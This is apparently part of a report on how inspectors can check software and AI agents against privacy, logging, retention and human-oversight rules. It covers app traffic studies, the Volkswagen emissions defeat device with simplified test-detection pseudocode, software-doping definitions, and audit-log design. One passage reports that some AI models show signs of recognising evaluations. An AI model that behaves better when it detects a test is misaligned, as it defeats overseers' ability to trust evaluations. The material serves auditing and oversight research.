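The data these apps failed to disclose was mostly harmless by the standards of the earlier studies. More than 95% of the undisclosed items were the phone's model or the build number of its software, which many apps send automatically through ready-made libraries. Only 4.8% of apps failed to disclose that they sent IP addresses or device identifiers, and 0.5% failed to disclose that they sent location. There is a case for counting the model name, because it can help to recognise a user when combined with other details, but a regulator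 who left it out would find a much lower rate of non-disclosure.

Moran and colleagues also compared the traffic with the Data Safety section, a form on each app's Play store page in which developers declare what data they collect. Of 2,441 apps with a completed form, 188 (7.7%) sent data that their developers had not declared. The form has fewer categories that the researchers could compare with traffic, so this result doesn't show that the forms are more accurate than the policies.

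Among 2,047 apps with both a form and a policy, 70.8% had a category of data in one that was missing from the other. The category was more often missing from the form, perhaps because many policies also cover the company's website.

Apple has had similar labels since 2020, and developers must also declare why they collect each type of data. Traffic alone rarely reveals the purpose, since an app might send the same identifier for advertising or to prevent fraud. Lalaine, a tool that Yue Xiao and colleagues published in 2023, also recorded which part of the app's code triggered each transmission. If the code belonged to an advertising library, the purpose was probably advertising. Xiao's team applied the tool to 5,102 iPhone apps and found many whose labels left out or misstated what the apps did.

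App stores' privacy labels are easier to check than privacy policies because developers pick from a fixed list. Claims about what an AI system logs would also be easier to check if a standard made the provider fill in a form listing the logged events.

### Comparing the rates with static scans

Tests that run apps report fewer mismatches than static scans do:

| Study | Method | Apps compared | With at least one mismatch |
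|---|---|---|---|
| Zimmeck, 2017 | Static | 9,050 with a policy | 84% |
| Andow and colleagues, 2020 | Running | 13,796 with a policy and a recorded flow | 42.4% |
| Moran and colleagues, 2026 | Running | 2,187 with a policy | 22.5% |
| Moran and colleagues, 2026 | Running | 2,441 with a store label | 7.7% |

These rates don't show that apps have improved, because the studies counted apps differently and looked for different types of data. Andow and colleagues excluded 23,488 apps for which they had no recorded flows. Their rate would have been about 16% if they had counted those apps as having no mismatch. Moran and colleagues included such apps, and their rate would have risen from 22.5% to 39.3% if they had counted only the apps that sent personal data.

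Static and dynamic results differ partly because static scans count code that never runs, and partly because test runs miss some code that does run. Nobody has measured how much each contributes.

### What a recorded flow proves

A recorded flow proves that one version of an app, on one phone and with one series of taps, sent certain data to a certain address. This is the kind of evidence COPPA requires, and a regulator can repeat the test. Reyes and colleagues and Reardon and colleagues say the method produces no false positives. Kollnig and colleagues are more cautious, because a tester may mistake Android's own background traffic, such as a calendar update, for the app's. Moran and colleagues avoided most of this confusion by intercepting only the tested app's traffic. Even a correctly attributed flow doesn't prove a breach of law by itself.

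A test that records no flow proves much less than one that records a flow, and how much it proves depends on the number of runs and how the tester chose the inputs. Suppose an inspector runs the ten-line loan program on 300 applications drawn at random from those a bank receives, and every one leaves a log entry. If 1% of the bank's applications went unlogged, the chance of this result would be 0.99^300, or about 5%, so she can be fairly confident that the true unlogged share is below 1%. The calculation doesn't work if she makes up the applications herself, because she may leave out the large loans that the program never logs.

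## Investigations of software that behaved differently under test

Random test inputs don't help an inspector if the program detects the test and behaves better during it. The best-documented example is the engine software in Volkswagen's diesel cars, which ran the full emission controls only during official tests. The cars passed in the laboratory, and only measurements on the road showed the excess emissions. Researchers later analysed the software and found the code that recognised a test.

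### From the laboratory to the road

In most countries a new car model has to pass an emissions test on a chassis dynamometer, a device that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place. The driver follows a fixed speed profile, such as the US FTP-75, which covers 17.8 kilometres in 31 minutes. Regulators publish the profile and the other conditions so that anyone can repeat the test, but manufacturers then also know what their software will encounter. The test covers only the code paths that one drive triggers.

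The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, commissioned West Virginia University to measure emissions from diesel cars in ordinary driving. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes how the team fitted three cars with portable measuring equipment and drove them over five routes in California. Two of the cars also took the laboratory test. The limit for nitrogen oxides was about 0.04 grams per kilometre.

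| Car | Laboratory test | Five road routes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.022 g/km, below the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| B | 0.016 g/km, below the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| C | Not tested | At or below the limit, but about 10 times the limit on hills |

The team had checked all three cars for error codes, so a fault was an unlikely explanation for the excess emissions. Cold engines could not explain them either, because the road tests started with warm engines, which normally emit less. Car B averaged six times the limit on a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometres, but it stayed below the limit on some flat stretches under cruise control, so its emission controls could clearly work on the road.

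Thompson and colleagues limited their conclusions to these three cars, and their measurements could not show why the emissions were so high. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the California Air Resources Board demanded an explanation from Volkswagen. According to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, the company admitted in September 2015 that its cars had a second set of engine settings, intended to run only during certification tests. The EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts emissions in normal driving at up to 40 times the limit. According to the US Department of Justice, the charges to which Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017 included using cheating software to get around testing and destroying documents.

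The discovery came from a project awarded only about $69,000, according to Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the West Virginia investigators, who noted in a presentation that "Serendipity played a major role".

### How the software recognised a test

Volkswagen's admission did not explain how the software worked. The researchers Felix Domke and Daniel Lange published some technical findings about one model, and in 2017 Contag, Li and colleagues gave a detailed account in *How They Did It*. They examined the firmware (the software stored in a device) of a Bosch engine control unit, along with Bosch documentation that car-tuning enthusiasts trade online. As far as they could tell, Bosch wrote all the code, and the car makers adapted it to each model by setting constants.

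The test-recognition function had the innocent name "acoustic condition". When the engine started, the software assumed that a test was under way unless the temperature or air pressure was extreme. It then tried to rule a test out by comparing the distance driven with stored curves, each pair of which enclosed one or more official test profiles. In simplified form:

```
for k, (lower, upper) in enumerate(test_profiles):
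    if distance < lower(seconds) or distance > upper(seconds):
        ruled_out[k] = True        # stays true for the rest of the drive
if all(ruled_out):
    mode = "road"
```

The engine normally kept its clean settings as long as the car's progress fitted at least one profile. Once the car had deviated from all of them, the software could change the fuel injection and recirculate less exhaust gas. Less recirculation produces more nitrogen oxides but less soot, which puts less load on the soot filter.

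This design works even if it is often wrong in one direction. A car that stays in test mode on an ordinary drive runs cleaner than it needs to, whereas a car that leaves test mode in the laboratory could fail the test. General Motors used a cruder version in Cadillacs from 1991 to 1995. Official tests took place with the air conditioning off, so the software treated air conditioning being on as a sign that no test was under way. The company paid an $11 million fine.

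Volkswagen's version became more elaborate over time. Firmware for the Passat from December 2014, when California was already investigating, had ten profiles, one of which was loose enough to match ten known tests. The software also ruled out each of the last three profiles if the driver turned the steering wheel more than 20 degrees for over a second, since a car on a dynamometer doesn't need to be steered.

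### Searching the firmware

Contag and colleagues then built a static analysis tool, CurveDiff, to look for this logic in other firmware. They chose static analysis because they could not easily run the firmware outside a car. The tool does the following:

1. It translates the firmware into a form that is easier to analyse and finds the standard function that reads a value off a stored curve. Much of the firmware uses this function for harmless purposes.
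2. It looks for pairs of calls to the function that use the same input but different curves, and whose results feed into the same range check. This is the pattern of a lower and an upper limit.
3. It extracts the two curves and checks whether a published test profile fits between them. The published profiles give speed, so the tool first converts them into distance.

The method doesn't depend on the names programmers chose, so renaming the "acoustic condition" would not have hidden it. A match is also hard to explain innocently, because few legitimate functions would need the distance profile of an official emissions test. An analysis took less than two minutes on average.

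| Step | Firmware images |
|---|---|
| Tried | 963 |
| Timed out or failed | 39 |
| Analysed | 924 |
| Contained the test-recognition logic | 406 (44% of those analysed) |
| Had at least one active test profile | 333 (36%) |
| Confirmed to change exhaust recirculation | 247 (27%) |

The differences between the last three rows matter to anyone using such a scan as evidence. In 73 images the logic was present, but the manufacturer had set every profile to values that no drive could match. Some images dated 2016, after Volkswagen's admission, still contained matching profiles, but this alone does not prove that the cars still polluted more on the road. The scan could distinguish these cases because the firmware, unlike the loan program, contained its settings as well as its code.

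Contag and colleagues checked some of the results by hand but gave no precision or recall. Recall must be low for other kinds of cheating, as their second case, the Fiat 500X, shows. They found no curves in its software, which cleaned out the car's nitrogen oxide trap less often once the engine had run for 1,600 seconds, about as long as official tests last. Fiat Chrysler had denied that its diesel cars could detect a laboratory test, and a timer does not detect one. The researchers found the timer by reading the documentation and firmware for that car, and CurveDiff would have missed it. Their scan of Volkswagen firmware was so effective because they already knew what to look for.

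### Software doping as a formal condition

An inspector who doesn't know the trick in advance needs a specification that covers tricks based on timers, curves and steering wheels alike. *Is your software on dope?* (D'Argenio, Barthe and colleagues, 2017) proposes one. It describes software as doped if its maker has hidden a function in it that deliberately favours some party against the interest of the user or society. Intention is hard to establish from a program. For example, an iPhone update that disabled phones after unauthorised repairs looked deliberate but turned out to be a mistake. The paper's formal definitions therefore concern only behaviour.

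The definition that fits the emissions case is called robust cleanness. It requires a contract that sets out the standard inputs (those of the official test), a way to measure how far apart two inputs or two outputs are, and two limits, κ_in and κ_out. For a program P that always gives the same output for the same input, the condition is:

if distance(i, i′) ≤ κ_in, then distance(P(i), P(i′)) ≤ κ_out

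The condition must hold for every standard input i and every other input i′. It means that a drive that differs only a little from the official test must not produce very different emissions. Because the condition compares two runs, it is a hyperproperty. It resembles common definitions of robustness for AI models.

D'Argenio and colleagues illustrate it with a toy engine. The input is the throttle position, which ranges from just above 0 to 2, and the official test uses only values up to 1. The software decides how much cleaning fluid to inject into the exhaust:

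```
def nitrogen_oxides(throttle):
    if throttle <= 1:                  # values used in the official test
        fluid = throttle ** 2
    else:
        fluid = throttle               # less fluid on the road
    return throttle ** 3 / (2 * fluid)
```

A version that did not treat the test differently would use the first formula for the fluid everywhere. Suppose that κ_out is 1 and κ_in is 2, so that every throttle position counts as close enough to the test.

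| | Honest version | Doped version |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions at throttle 1 (in the test) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Emissions at throttle 2 (outside it) | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Difference | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Allowed difference | 1 | 1 |

The official test can't distinguish the two versions, but the doped one violates the condition. The honest one satisfies it for every pair of inputs because its emissions never exceed 1. If the contract allowed a difference of 2, the doped version would pass too, so the result depends on who sets the limits. The condition also doesn't cover inputs further than κ_in from the test, so a manufacturer could still cheat there.

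### Searching for a violation, and watching for one in use

A tester can't try every drive that resembles the official one, so *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (Biewer, Baum and colleagues, 2023) uses a program to search for one that produces an emissions violation. The program starts from the official European speed profile, makes random changes of up to 15 km/h, and mostly keeps those that bring the predicted emissions closer to a violation.

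They tried this on two Audi A6 diesels, using recordings of ordinary drives to predict what each car would emit. For the 2020 car, they predicted 86 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre on the official profile, and their contract allowed a difference of 88. The search found a drive with predicted emissions of 182, a difference of 96, which is above the limit. For its 2021 successor, they predicted 9 milligrams on the official profile, and 100 searches found nothing above 11. They didn't drive either profile with a real car, so the result for the older Audi is a reason to test it, not evidence of doping.

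The second half of the paper applies the same idea to human oversight. Its example is an invented university where software scores PhD applicants and an employee has to catch unfair scores. A monitor can't check a hyperproperty from a single run, so this one creates more runs. For each real applicant, it generates similar ones, has the software score them, and looks for a pair whose scores differ by more than the contract allows for applicants that similar.

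The paper's appendix gives figures for a similar system that scores job applicants on five marks between 0 and 1. John has a skills mark of 0.20. The invented applicant has 0.13 and is otherwise identical. The distance between them is 0.031, and for that distance the contract allows their overall scores to differ by at most 0.126. John scores 0.67 and the invented applicant 0.49, a difference of 0.18, so the monitor would report a violation if its search found this pair. The overseer would see both applicants and could decide whether the lower skills mark justifies a gap that large.

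Every violation the monitor reports is a real violation of the contract, but the search stops after a set time and can miss others. Biewer and colleagues warn that an overseer might wrongly take the absence of a warning as proof of fairness. They call their example a toy and had not yet tested the monitor with users. They also regard the choice of a suitable contract as an open problem. The deployer needs permission to run the scoring software many times for each applicant, which it may not have if the model belongs to another company. Unlike a pre-market test, the monitor checks the system while it is making real decisions, so good behaviour in an earlier test doesn't affect the result.

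### Test recognition without a line of code

In 2026, AI developers reported in system cards, the documents they publish with new models, that some models show signs of recognising evaluations. Reading the source code would not reveal this behaviour. Volkswagen's firmware contained the test profiles and an explicit comparison with them, so a static tool could find both. The code that runs a neural network mostly multiplies the input by the weights, layer after layer, and the same instructions run whether the input comes from an evaluator or a customer. If the model behaves differently in the two cases, the difference comes from the weights, and there is no "if" statement for a tool to find. An inspector can still compare behaviour in the test with behaviour in ordinary use, as the West Virginia team did, provided someone has recorded the ordinary use.

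### Why cases don't give a rate

The Volkswagen case proves that software can recognise an official test and pass it for years, and it shows which methods of investigation worked. It doesn't show how many products do the same. West Virginia University tested only three cars. Contag and colleagues took their firmware from Volkswagen's repair portal and from tuning enthusiasts, often with several versions for the same model, so the 44% is not the share of cars on the road that have the logic, let alone of cars from all manufacturers.

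After the scandal, the British, German and French governments tested almost 150 diesel models on the road. According to an article from the University of Michigan, about 90% exceeded the limit they had met in the laboratory, by a factor of more than six on average. The manufacturers argued that their cars qualified for legal exemptions for situations such as driving up a mountain. An engine can also pollute more on the road because road driving is harder, even if its software has no code that recognises a test.

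Collections of cases have the same limitation, because they include only what somebody has noticed and are less likely to include programs that hide their behaviour well. *Facets of Software Doping* (Barthe, 2018) reviews known examples of doped software, and D'Argenio and colleagues mention phones that ran faster when they detected a benchmark test. To estimate how common test recognition is, researchers would need to measure a random sample of products in both the official test and ordinary use, and explain every difference they found.

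## Code scans, run-time records and log checks for record-keeping

An inspector who wants to compare an AI system's behaviour in a test with its behaviour in ordinary use needs a record of the ordinary use, which is roughly what Article 12 of the AI Act requires. A tool can easily detect logging code in a program. Establishing that the log is complete is much harder, because a missing entry leaves no trace in the log and the source code usually doesn't determine how long entries are kept.

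### One agent, four checks

Suppose a bank replaces its loan program with an AI agent. A language model decides which tool to use next, such as one that fetches a credit report or one that pays out a loan. Ordinary code then runs the tool and logs the call:

```
 1  import structlog
 2  audit_log = structlog.get_logger()
 3  def use_tool(name, inputs):
 4      try:
 5          result = TOOLS[name](**inputs)
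 6          audit_log.info("tool call", tool=name, inputs=inputs)
 7          return result
 8      except TimeoutError:
 9          return "No reply from the tool. Try again."
```

Line 5 runs the tool and line 6 logs the call. If the tool doesn't reply in time, the program jumps from line 5 to line 8, skips the log entry and tells the model to try again. But the payment server may have paid out the loan and replied too late. In that case, if the second attempt succeeds, the bank has paid twice but its log shows only one payout.

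The simplest check is a keyword scan. Drako, a tool that scans the code of AI agents, has a rule for Article 12 that searches a project's Python files for names such as "audit_log", "audit_trail" and "structlog". According to its documentation, the project fails only if no file contains any such name. The bank's agent passes because line 2 alone contains two of the names, and it would still pass if someone deleted line 6 so that the agent logged nothing. The ten-line loan program keeps a log but uses none of the six names that the documentation lists. It might therefore fail, though the rule also covers names that the documentation leaves out. Drako then reports a pass or fail for each article of the Act. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026) describes a memory store for AI agents with a more cautious AI Act checker, which gives no verdict until the user supplies the system's intended use and evidence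 about its deployment.

A path check, which reports any route that skips the logging command, finds the route through lines 5, 8 and 9. It would also report the route on which the model calls a tool that doesn't exist. Nothing happens outside the program in that case, so most people would call this a false alarm, unless the bank counts failed attempts as relevant events. The fix is to write one entry before line 5 and another once the outcome is known. If the second entry is missing, the bank knows to check the payment server to find out what happened.

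There is little evidence on how well path checks work on real agents. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists as an open problem whether static analysis can predict from an agent's code which parts of its record will be missing.

A test run confirms the gap only if the error occurs. If one tool call in 1,000 times out, a tester has an 18% chance of seeing a timeout in 200 calls and needs about 3,000 calls for a 95% chance. She can confirm the gap in one call if she replaces the payout tool with a stand-in that records the payout and then reports a timeout. But she has to think of testing this error first, and she could get the idea from the path check.

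The fourth check is to read the log. It shows one payout, with the tool's name and inputs, and nothing looks wrong.

None of the four checks shows whether the bank will still have the entry in six months. By default, structlog only prints entries to the screen, so whether they are stored, and for how long, depends on the bank's servers.

### What developers log

Keyword scans for logging commands also return false matches. Foalem, Khomh and Li (2023), in *Studying Logging Practice in Machine Learning-based Applications*, searched the code of 110 open-source machine-learning projects for function calls with names such as "log", "info" and "warn". They had to remove matches like "dialog", "login" and "numpy.log" (the logarithm) by hand, which could not be done for a whole market. This left about 21,000 logging statements.

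One study of machine-learning projects found fewer logging statements per line of code than earlier studies had found in Java, Android and C/C++ programs. In a random sample of about 2,000 statements, most were in the code that trains the model and recorded its settings and performance. These logs help developers choose the best model, but they don't record what the system does after it goes on sale, such as how it handles a loan application. A project could therefore contain hundreds of logging statements, pass a keyword scan, and record none of the events that matter to a deployer.

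The sample is weak evidence about commercial high-risk systems. Half of the projects had 20 or fewer stars on GitHub, the code-sharing site, and the study predates most AI agents.

*Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?*, a 2026 study, reviews earlier research on ordinary software, including a finding that large Microsoft systems typically logged in particular places, such as where the code handles errors or checks what a function has returned. This would make the bank's agent unusual, since it logs successes and skips an error. Programs that log only errors may be more common, and they could be a worse problem under Article 12 because they keep no record of routine refusals. The study also cites a finding that developers change 20% to 45% of logging statements at some point, often soon after writing them, so a clean result for one version may not hold for the next.

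### Which events to log: evidence from health software

Makers of hospital software have had logging duties for much longer than AI developers, and their experience suggests that much of the difficulty is in choosing which events to log. *Measuring the Forensic-ability of User Activity Logs* (King, 2016) cites a 2011 survey in which the most common privacy breach was employees snooping in the records of colleagues, relatives or celebrities. To catch snooping, a log has to show who viewed a record as well as who changed it. In an earlier poster, based on work with Laurie Williams, King reported that health-record systems failed to log some views of data, some grants of user privileges and some access to the log itself.

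For the dissertation, King developed a way to test logs without reading code:

1. Take the documents that describe the software and pull out every verb with its object, such as "edit immunizations".
2. Decide which of these pairs the software has to log. King wrote 12 rules for this. For example, anything that displays data counts as a view, but "choose to create" doesn't count, because choosing is not yet an action in the software.
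3. Perform each action through the software's ordinary screens and look for the entry in the log.

| System | Actions that left the required log entry |
|---|---|
| iTrust, an open-source health-record system | 58% |
| A commercial health-record system | 36% |
| Open Conference System, for organising academic conferences | 9% |

These percentages depend on King's strict standard, which requires a log entry every time someone views data. A developer who thought only changes needed logging would have scored the same systems higher.

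The 12 rules covered 96% of the 3,513 verb-object pairs in three documents. King then tested whether the rules help other people, in a controlled experiment published as *To log, or not to log* (King, Stallings and colleagues, 2017). In the experiment, 103 graduate students read sentences from software documents, decided whether each described something the software had to log, and listed the events. They worked first unaided and then with one of three methods: existing industry standards, a method that starts from the sensitive data, or King's rules.

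No method was significantly better than the others. Unaided, the students recognised 62% of the sentences that contained an event to log, and with a method they recognised 55%. They recognised more of the sentences without such an event (86%, up from 55%), but King suspects that many had begun to guess "no". The students learned their method from a written page and had three minutes per sentence, so professionals with more time would probably do better. But two researchers who classified the pairs for King also often disagreed about words like "provide", which can mean creating data or displaying it.

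If trained readers can't agree on what "provide" requires, they will find "relevant events" in Article 12 no easier to interpret. US regulators dealt with this problem in health software by referring to a list. The certification rule on the US government page *Auditable events and tamper-resistance* (2020) requires the software to be able to record the actions set out in a separate standard. The software must also record whether the audit log is on or off. A similar rule for AI would catch a bank that had set its logging level to "warning" and so silently left its log empty.

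Good logging software doesn't ensure that anyone uses it. The inspector general of the US health department surveyed 864 hospitals that had received public money for electronic records. According to the law firm King & Spalding, most of them rarely used their audit logs fully.

### What a record of an agent has to contain

Agents make the list longer, because they retry, delegate work to other agents and choose their own next steps. Nian and colleagues set out five conditions that a record must meet before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict on what an agent did:

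- Action recoverability: the record shows each relevant action in enough detail to reconstruct it. An entry for a database query without the text of the query fails.
- Lifecycle coverage: the record shows the stages around an action, such as retries and approvals. An e-mail looks different if a filter had blocked an earlier version and the agent had reworded it.
- Policy checkability: the record contains the facts that a rule depends on.
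- Responsibility attribution: the auditor can trace an action back through tools and agents to the person who started it.
- Evidence integrity: nobody can alter the record unnoticed.

The bank's agent fails the first two conditions because its log omits the first payout and the retry. Nian and colleagues argue that each condition can fail while the others hold, but concede they have no formal proof that the list is complete.

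Nian and colleagues do prove a proposition about the third condition. If a rule requires a field that no log entry contains, it's impossible to tell from the log whether the system followed the rule, because a verdict requires every field that the rule depends on. They write that this isn't a deep result, but it has practical consequences. For example, a bank that logs a million payouts without the name of whoever approved them can't show from its log that anyone approved them.

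*Auditable Agents* also reports a scan of six well-known open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent. Agent Audit, a static tool from the same research group, produced 617 security findings and classified 269 of them as critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool function accepted input from the language model without checking it, which could let an attacker run commands or steal data. Whether a function checks its input doesn't show whether it logs its calls. Nian and colleagues argue that a project that neglects basic security is unlikely to keep trustworthy records, which is plausible, but the scan didn't test this claim.

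Some of the 617 may not be real problems either, since only 134 were in the scanner's highest confidence tier. When the group ran a later version of the scanner on OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, it produced 680 findings. Automatic sorting set aside 615 as likely false alarms, and the group had confirmed 31 of the remaining 65. If the sorting was right, between 5% and 10% of the raw findings were real problems. Most of the false alarms concerned the wide privileges OpenClaw deliberately gives its extensions, so the rate for the six projects could be quite different.

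A run-time layer can create the record itself instead of searching the code for one. Aegis, from the same group, sits between the model and its tools. It intercepts each call before the tool runs, checks it against the operator's rules, and then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It stores the tool's name, the inputs, the output, the time and the decision. Because it handles the call before the tool runs, a timeout would not hide the bank's first payout.

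In tests, Aegis blocked all 48 attacks the group had prepared and wrongly stopped 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and less than about 23 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to answer, so this delay is no reason to leave out such a layer. But the layer records only calls that pass through it, so if a developer lets the agent's code contact the payment server directly, the payout won't appear in the record.

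### Checking a log against the rules

Once a log exists, a program can compare it with the law. The best early method handles the facts that a log doesn't contain particularly well. Garg, Jia and Datta (2011), in *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*, started from the logical translation of HIPAA, the US medical privacy law, that Henry DeYoung and colleagues had made. Their algorithm takes a log L and a policy φ, and returns the part of the policy that it can't yet decide, φ′:

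reduce(L, φ) = φ′

It treats every fact as true, false or unknown. One of their examples is a simplified HIPAA rule. A hospital may send a patient's health information to someone else only if the recipient is the patient's doctor and the purpose is treatment, or if the patient has agreed beforehand. The rule covers infinitely many possible messages, but the hospital has sent only finitely many, so the algorithm looks those up. It then fills in whatever the log settles and simplifies the rest. Suppose the log shows three messages about Alice's medication and records every consent:

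| Message | What the log settles | What the algorithm returns |
|---|---|---|
| To Alice's doctor, labelled "surgery" | The recipient is her doctor, and she gave no consent | A question for a person: is surgery a kind of treatment? |
| To her employer, after she agreed | She gave consent | Nothing left to check |
| To her employer, without her agreement | The recipient isn't her doctor, and she gave no consent | A violation |

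The algorithm handles deadlines in the same way. Under another rule, a hospital must answer a patient's request for her records within 30 days. If Alice asks on 1 March and the algorithm runs on 10 March, it returns the condition that the hospital must answer by 31 March. In April, the hospital can run the algorithm again on the longer log without repeating the earlier checks.

Garg and colleagues proved that the algorithm always finishes and that its answer is correct, meaning that any later version of the log satisfies the original policy exactly when it satisfies the remainder. They also proved that the remainder contains only facts that the log doesn't settle. An inspector can therefore check more than the proposition in *Auditable Agents* would suggest. If a hospital never logged consent, then under the proposition the whole rule would be undecidable, but the algorithm would still clear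 every message sent to the patient's own doctor for treatment and return only the others.

HIPAA has 84 clauses on sending health information. Garg and colleagues estimated that a program could settle every fact in 17 of them and at least 80% of the facts in another 24. In the other 43, people would have to decide more than a fifth of the facts, such as whether a hospital believed that a death was suspicious. The estimates assume that the log contains the facts left to the program and that they are correct. The sender has to label each message with the patient's name, the kind of information and the purpose. The program can't detect a false label or a message that nobody logged.

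### From a log entry to a legal finding

Ordinary logs of AI agents have no such labels. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) argues that a log can therefore meet the letter of Article 12 and still be useless for deciding whether somebody broke a rule. To support a legal finding, a record must show which legal category an event belongs to, for example that a file contained protected data. It must also show the relation on which the finding depends, for example that a message drew on a particular file.

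Janssen's main example has two agents in one company. Agent A is allowed to read confidential documents about a planned takeover, and agent B is allowed to send messages to the company's traders. The log records that A read the documents and that B later sent a message. The company has broken the rules only if information from the documents ended up in the message, but the log doesn't record where B's information came from.

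| Question | What a plain log shows | What it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Did protected data leave the company? | The agent sent something | The kind of data and whether the recipient was outside |
| Did confidential information reach the traders? | One agent read, another sent | A link from the source to the message |
| Was the agent's authority valid? | The agent used it | When someone granted or withdrew it, and for what |
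| Could a person have intervened? | The agent acted | Who had the authority to stop it, and how long they had |

The argument is valid, but its conclusion follows almost directly from Janssen's assumptions about what a plain log leaves out. Real inspectors can also read the message, interview staff and ask for other records, so they may reach a finding that the log alone can't support. Janssen has designed an experiment to test part of the argument. Three expert panels would judge the same cases, one from a plain log, one from a log with links between events, and one from a log with links and legal categories. If the first panel did as well as the third, the argument would be wrong or trivial for such cases. The July 2026 report has no results yet.

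Adding links and categories also gives a static tool more to check. The tool would have to confirm both that line 6 of the bank's agent runs and that the entry includes the right fields, and someone would have to decide what those fields are.

### Tamper-evident logs and missing entries

Even a log with all the right fields is poor evidence if the company can rewrite it before the inspector arrives. A tamper-evident log makes such changes detectable. The usual technique is a hash chain. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any text into a short fingerprint, and changing a single character of the text gives a completely different one. Each entry in the chain gets a fingerprint that depends on the entry and on the fingerprint before it:

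h(n) = SHA-256( h(n−1), entry n )

If somebody changes entry 2 from "reject" to "accept", the fingerprint stored with entry 2 no longer matches. If they recalculate it, the fingerprint of entry 3 no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log. To check a log, a program recalculates the fingerprints in order and stops at the first mismatch. The audit log in *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* works this way.

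If someone deletes the last ten entries, the remaining chain is still valid. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* therefore stores the chain's length and last fingerprint separately, but on the same computer, and doesn't claim that this protects against someone who controls that computer. Such a person can also change an entry and recalculate the whole chain. An outside party that holds a recent fingerprint can detect both kinds of tampering.

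Nian and colleagues rank log protection in four levels: none, a log to which users can only add, a hash chain, and a log with digital signatures that others can verify. Signing old entries doesn't help much, since somebody may have altered them before they were signed. The AI Act doesn't require any of these techniques. As *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out, the Act prescribes outcomes such as traceability and leaves the architecture open.

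None of this would reveal the bank's missing payout. The agent never wrote the entry, so the chain is intact and every signature is valid. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, therefore treats integrity (nobody altered the entries) and completeness (every event has an entry) as separate conditions. No field in a log can reveal an event the agent never recorded, so an auditor has to test completeness by comparing the agent's log with an independent record.

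The agent's log and the outside record have to be checked against each other in both directions. At the bank, a payout on the payment server without an entry in the agent's log is an omission, and an entry without a payout may be a fabrication. The outside record must come from a system that every relevant action has to go through, such as the payment server, and the agent must not be able to write to it. Even then, an action that avoided both records would go undetected.

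Zhao judges claims like "every external action is logged" to be contradicted, supported or undecidable. One unlogged payout contradicts the claim. To support it, the auditor needs evidence that the outside record captured every action and that each action matches a log entry. If a record is missing, the claim is undecidable unless another action contradicts it.

Standards for agents are only partly catching up. Zhao examined a September 2026 internet standards draft on how agents should identify themselves and obtain permission. The draft requires tamper-evident audit records, but the minimum fields include the action but not details such as the recipient. An agent could therefore follow the draft and leave a tamper-evident record that it sent an e-mail, without recording who received it.

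### Keeping the logs for six months

Articles 19 and 26(6) require logs to be kept for at least six months, one of the few numbers in the Act's logging rules. A program can easily compare a retention period with that minimum, but it is difficult to find out how long the company actually keeps its logs.

In *ComplianceAtlas*, Driouich, Cao and colleagues (2026) built a system that reads a company's answers to a compliance questionnaire and classifies the gaps. For log retention, it checks whether the period the company states is shorter than six months. It got every such case right in a test with 41 questionnaire items from nine AI systems. But this shows only that the system read the answers correctly, since a company that writes "twelve months" and deletes its logs after thirty days would pass.

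Reading the retention settings is better. Drako's template for the AI Act sets retention for Drako's own audit log to 3,650 days (ten years) and attributes this to Article 12, which contains no retention period. *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) includes retention among seven automatic checks for Article 12, along with complete records and tamper evidence. These checks are part of a larger set that runs whenever a company updates its system, and some continue while the system is in use. Across two company systems, the full set reproduced every finding of a manual audit and cut the auditors' work by about 75%. Two systems are too few to estimate an error rate, and the paper doesn't report results for the retention check separately.

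A setting also affects only the process that applies it. Somebody may delete logs by hand to free disk space, or lose entries while moving data to a new server. In a worked example by Zhao, one hour of a server's log disappears during such a move, and the auditor can no longer decide whether an e-mail from that hour had the required approval.

The direct test is to ask for old entries. An inspector at the bank could draw 300 refusal letters at random from those between five and six months old and look for the log entry behind each one. If she finds all 300, she can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the entries from that month are missing. She can't draw the sample from the log itself, because it contains only the entries that have survived. If a system has been in use for only two months, this test isn't possible yet, and she has to rely on the settings.

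## Checking approval steps and stop controls in code

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people be able to overrule and stop a high-risk system. The usual way to let people overrule an agent that acts on its own is to require their approval before certain actions. A static analysis tool can check whether the agent could make a payment without that approval, but only if somebody has listed the actions that need approval and the tool can recognise the approval step in the code. Static analysis is less useful for checking a stop button, because it doesn't show how long the system takes to halt or what it leaves unfinished.

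### Security checks in the Linux kernel

Operating-system developers worked on a similar problem before AI agents existed. The Linux kernel has to check a program's permissions before letting it read a file or use the network. Around 2001, developers were adding Linux Security Modules, a framework of "hooks" throughout the kernel's source code. Each hook calls a security module that allows or refuses the operation. The developers placed the hooks by hand, so they could easily have missed one.

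Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger (2002), in *Using CQUAL for Static Analysis of Authorization Hook Placement*, tried to verify that a hook comes before every operation on certain kinds of data, such as files, network sockets and shared memory. CQUAL is a static tool that lets programmers attach labels to the variables in C code. The method has three rules:

1. Every variable that holds a protected object starts with the label "unchecked".
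2. Every function that reads or changes a protected object accepts only "checked" ones.
3. A hook changes the label from "unchecked" to "checked".

If a path through the kernel skips the hook, an unchecked object reaches a function that accepts only checked ones, and CQUAL reports an error. The kernel has too many variables to label by hand, so the researchers automated most of the labelling with a modified compiler and scripts.

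CQUAL reported 524 errors in four parts of Linux 2.4.9, and most were false alarms. Many involved functions that need no permission check because they only count how many programs are using an object or set up an empty one. The researchers listed these functions by hand and ran the analysis again, which left 126 errors.

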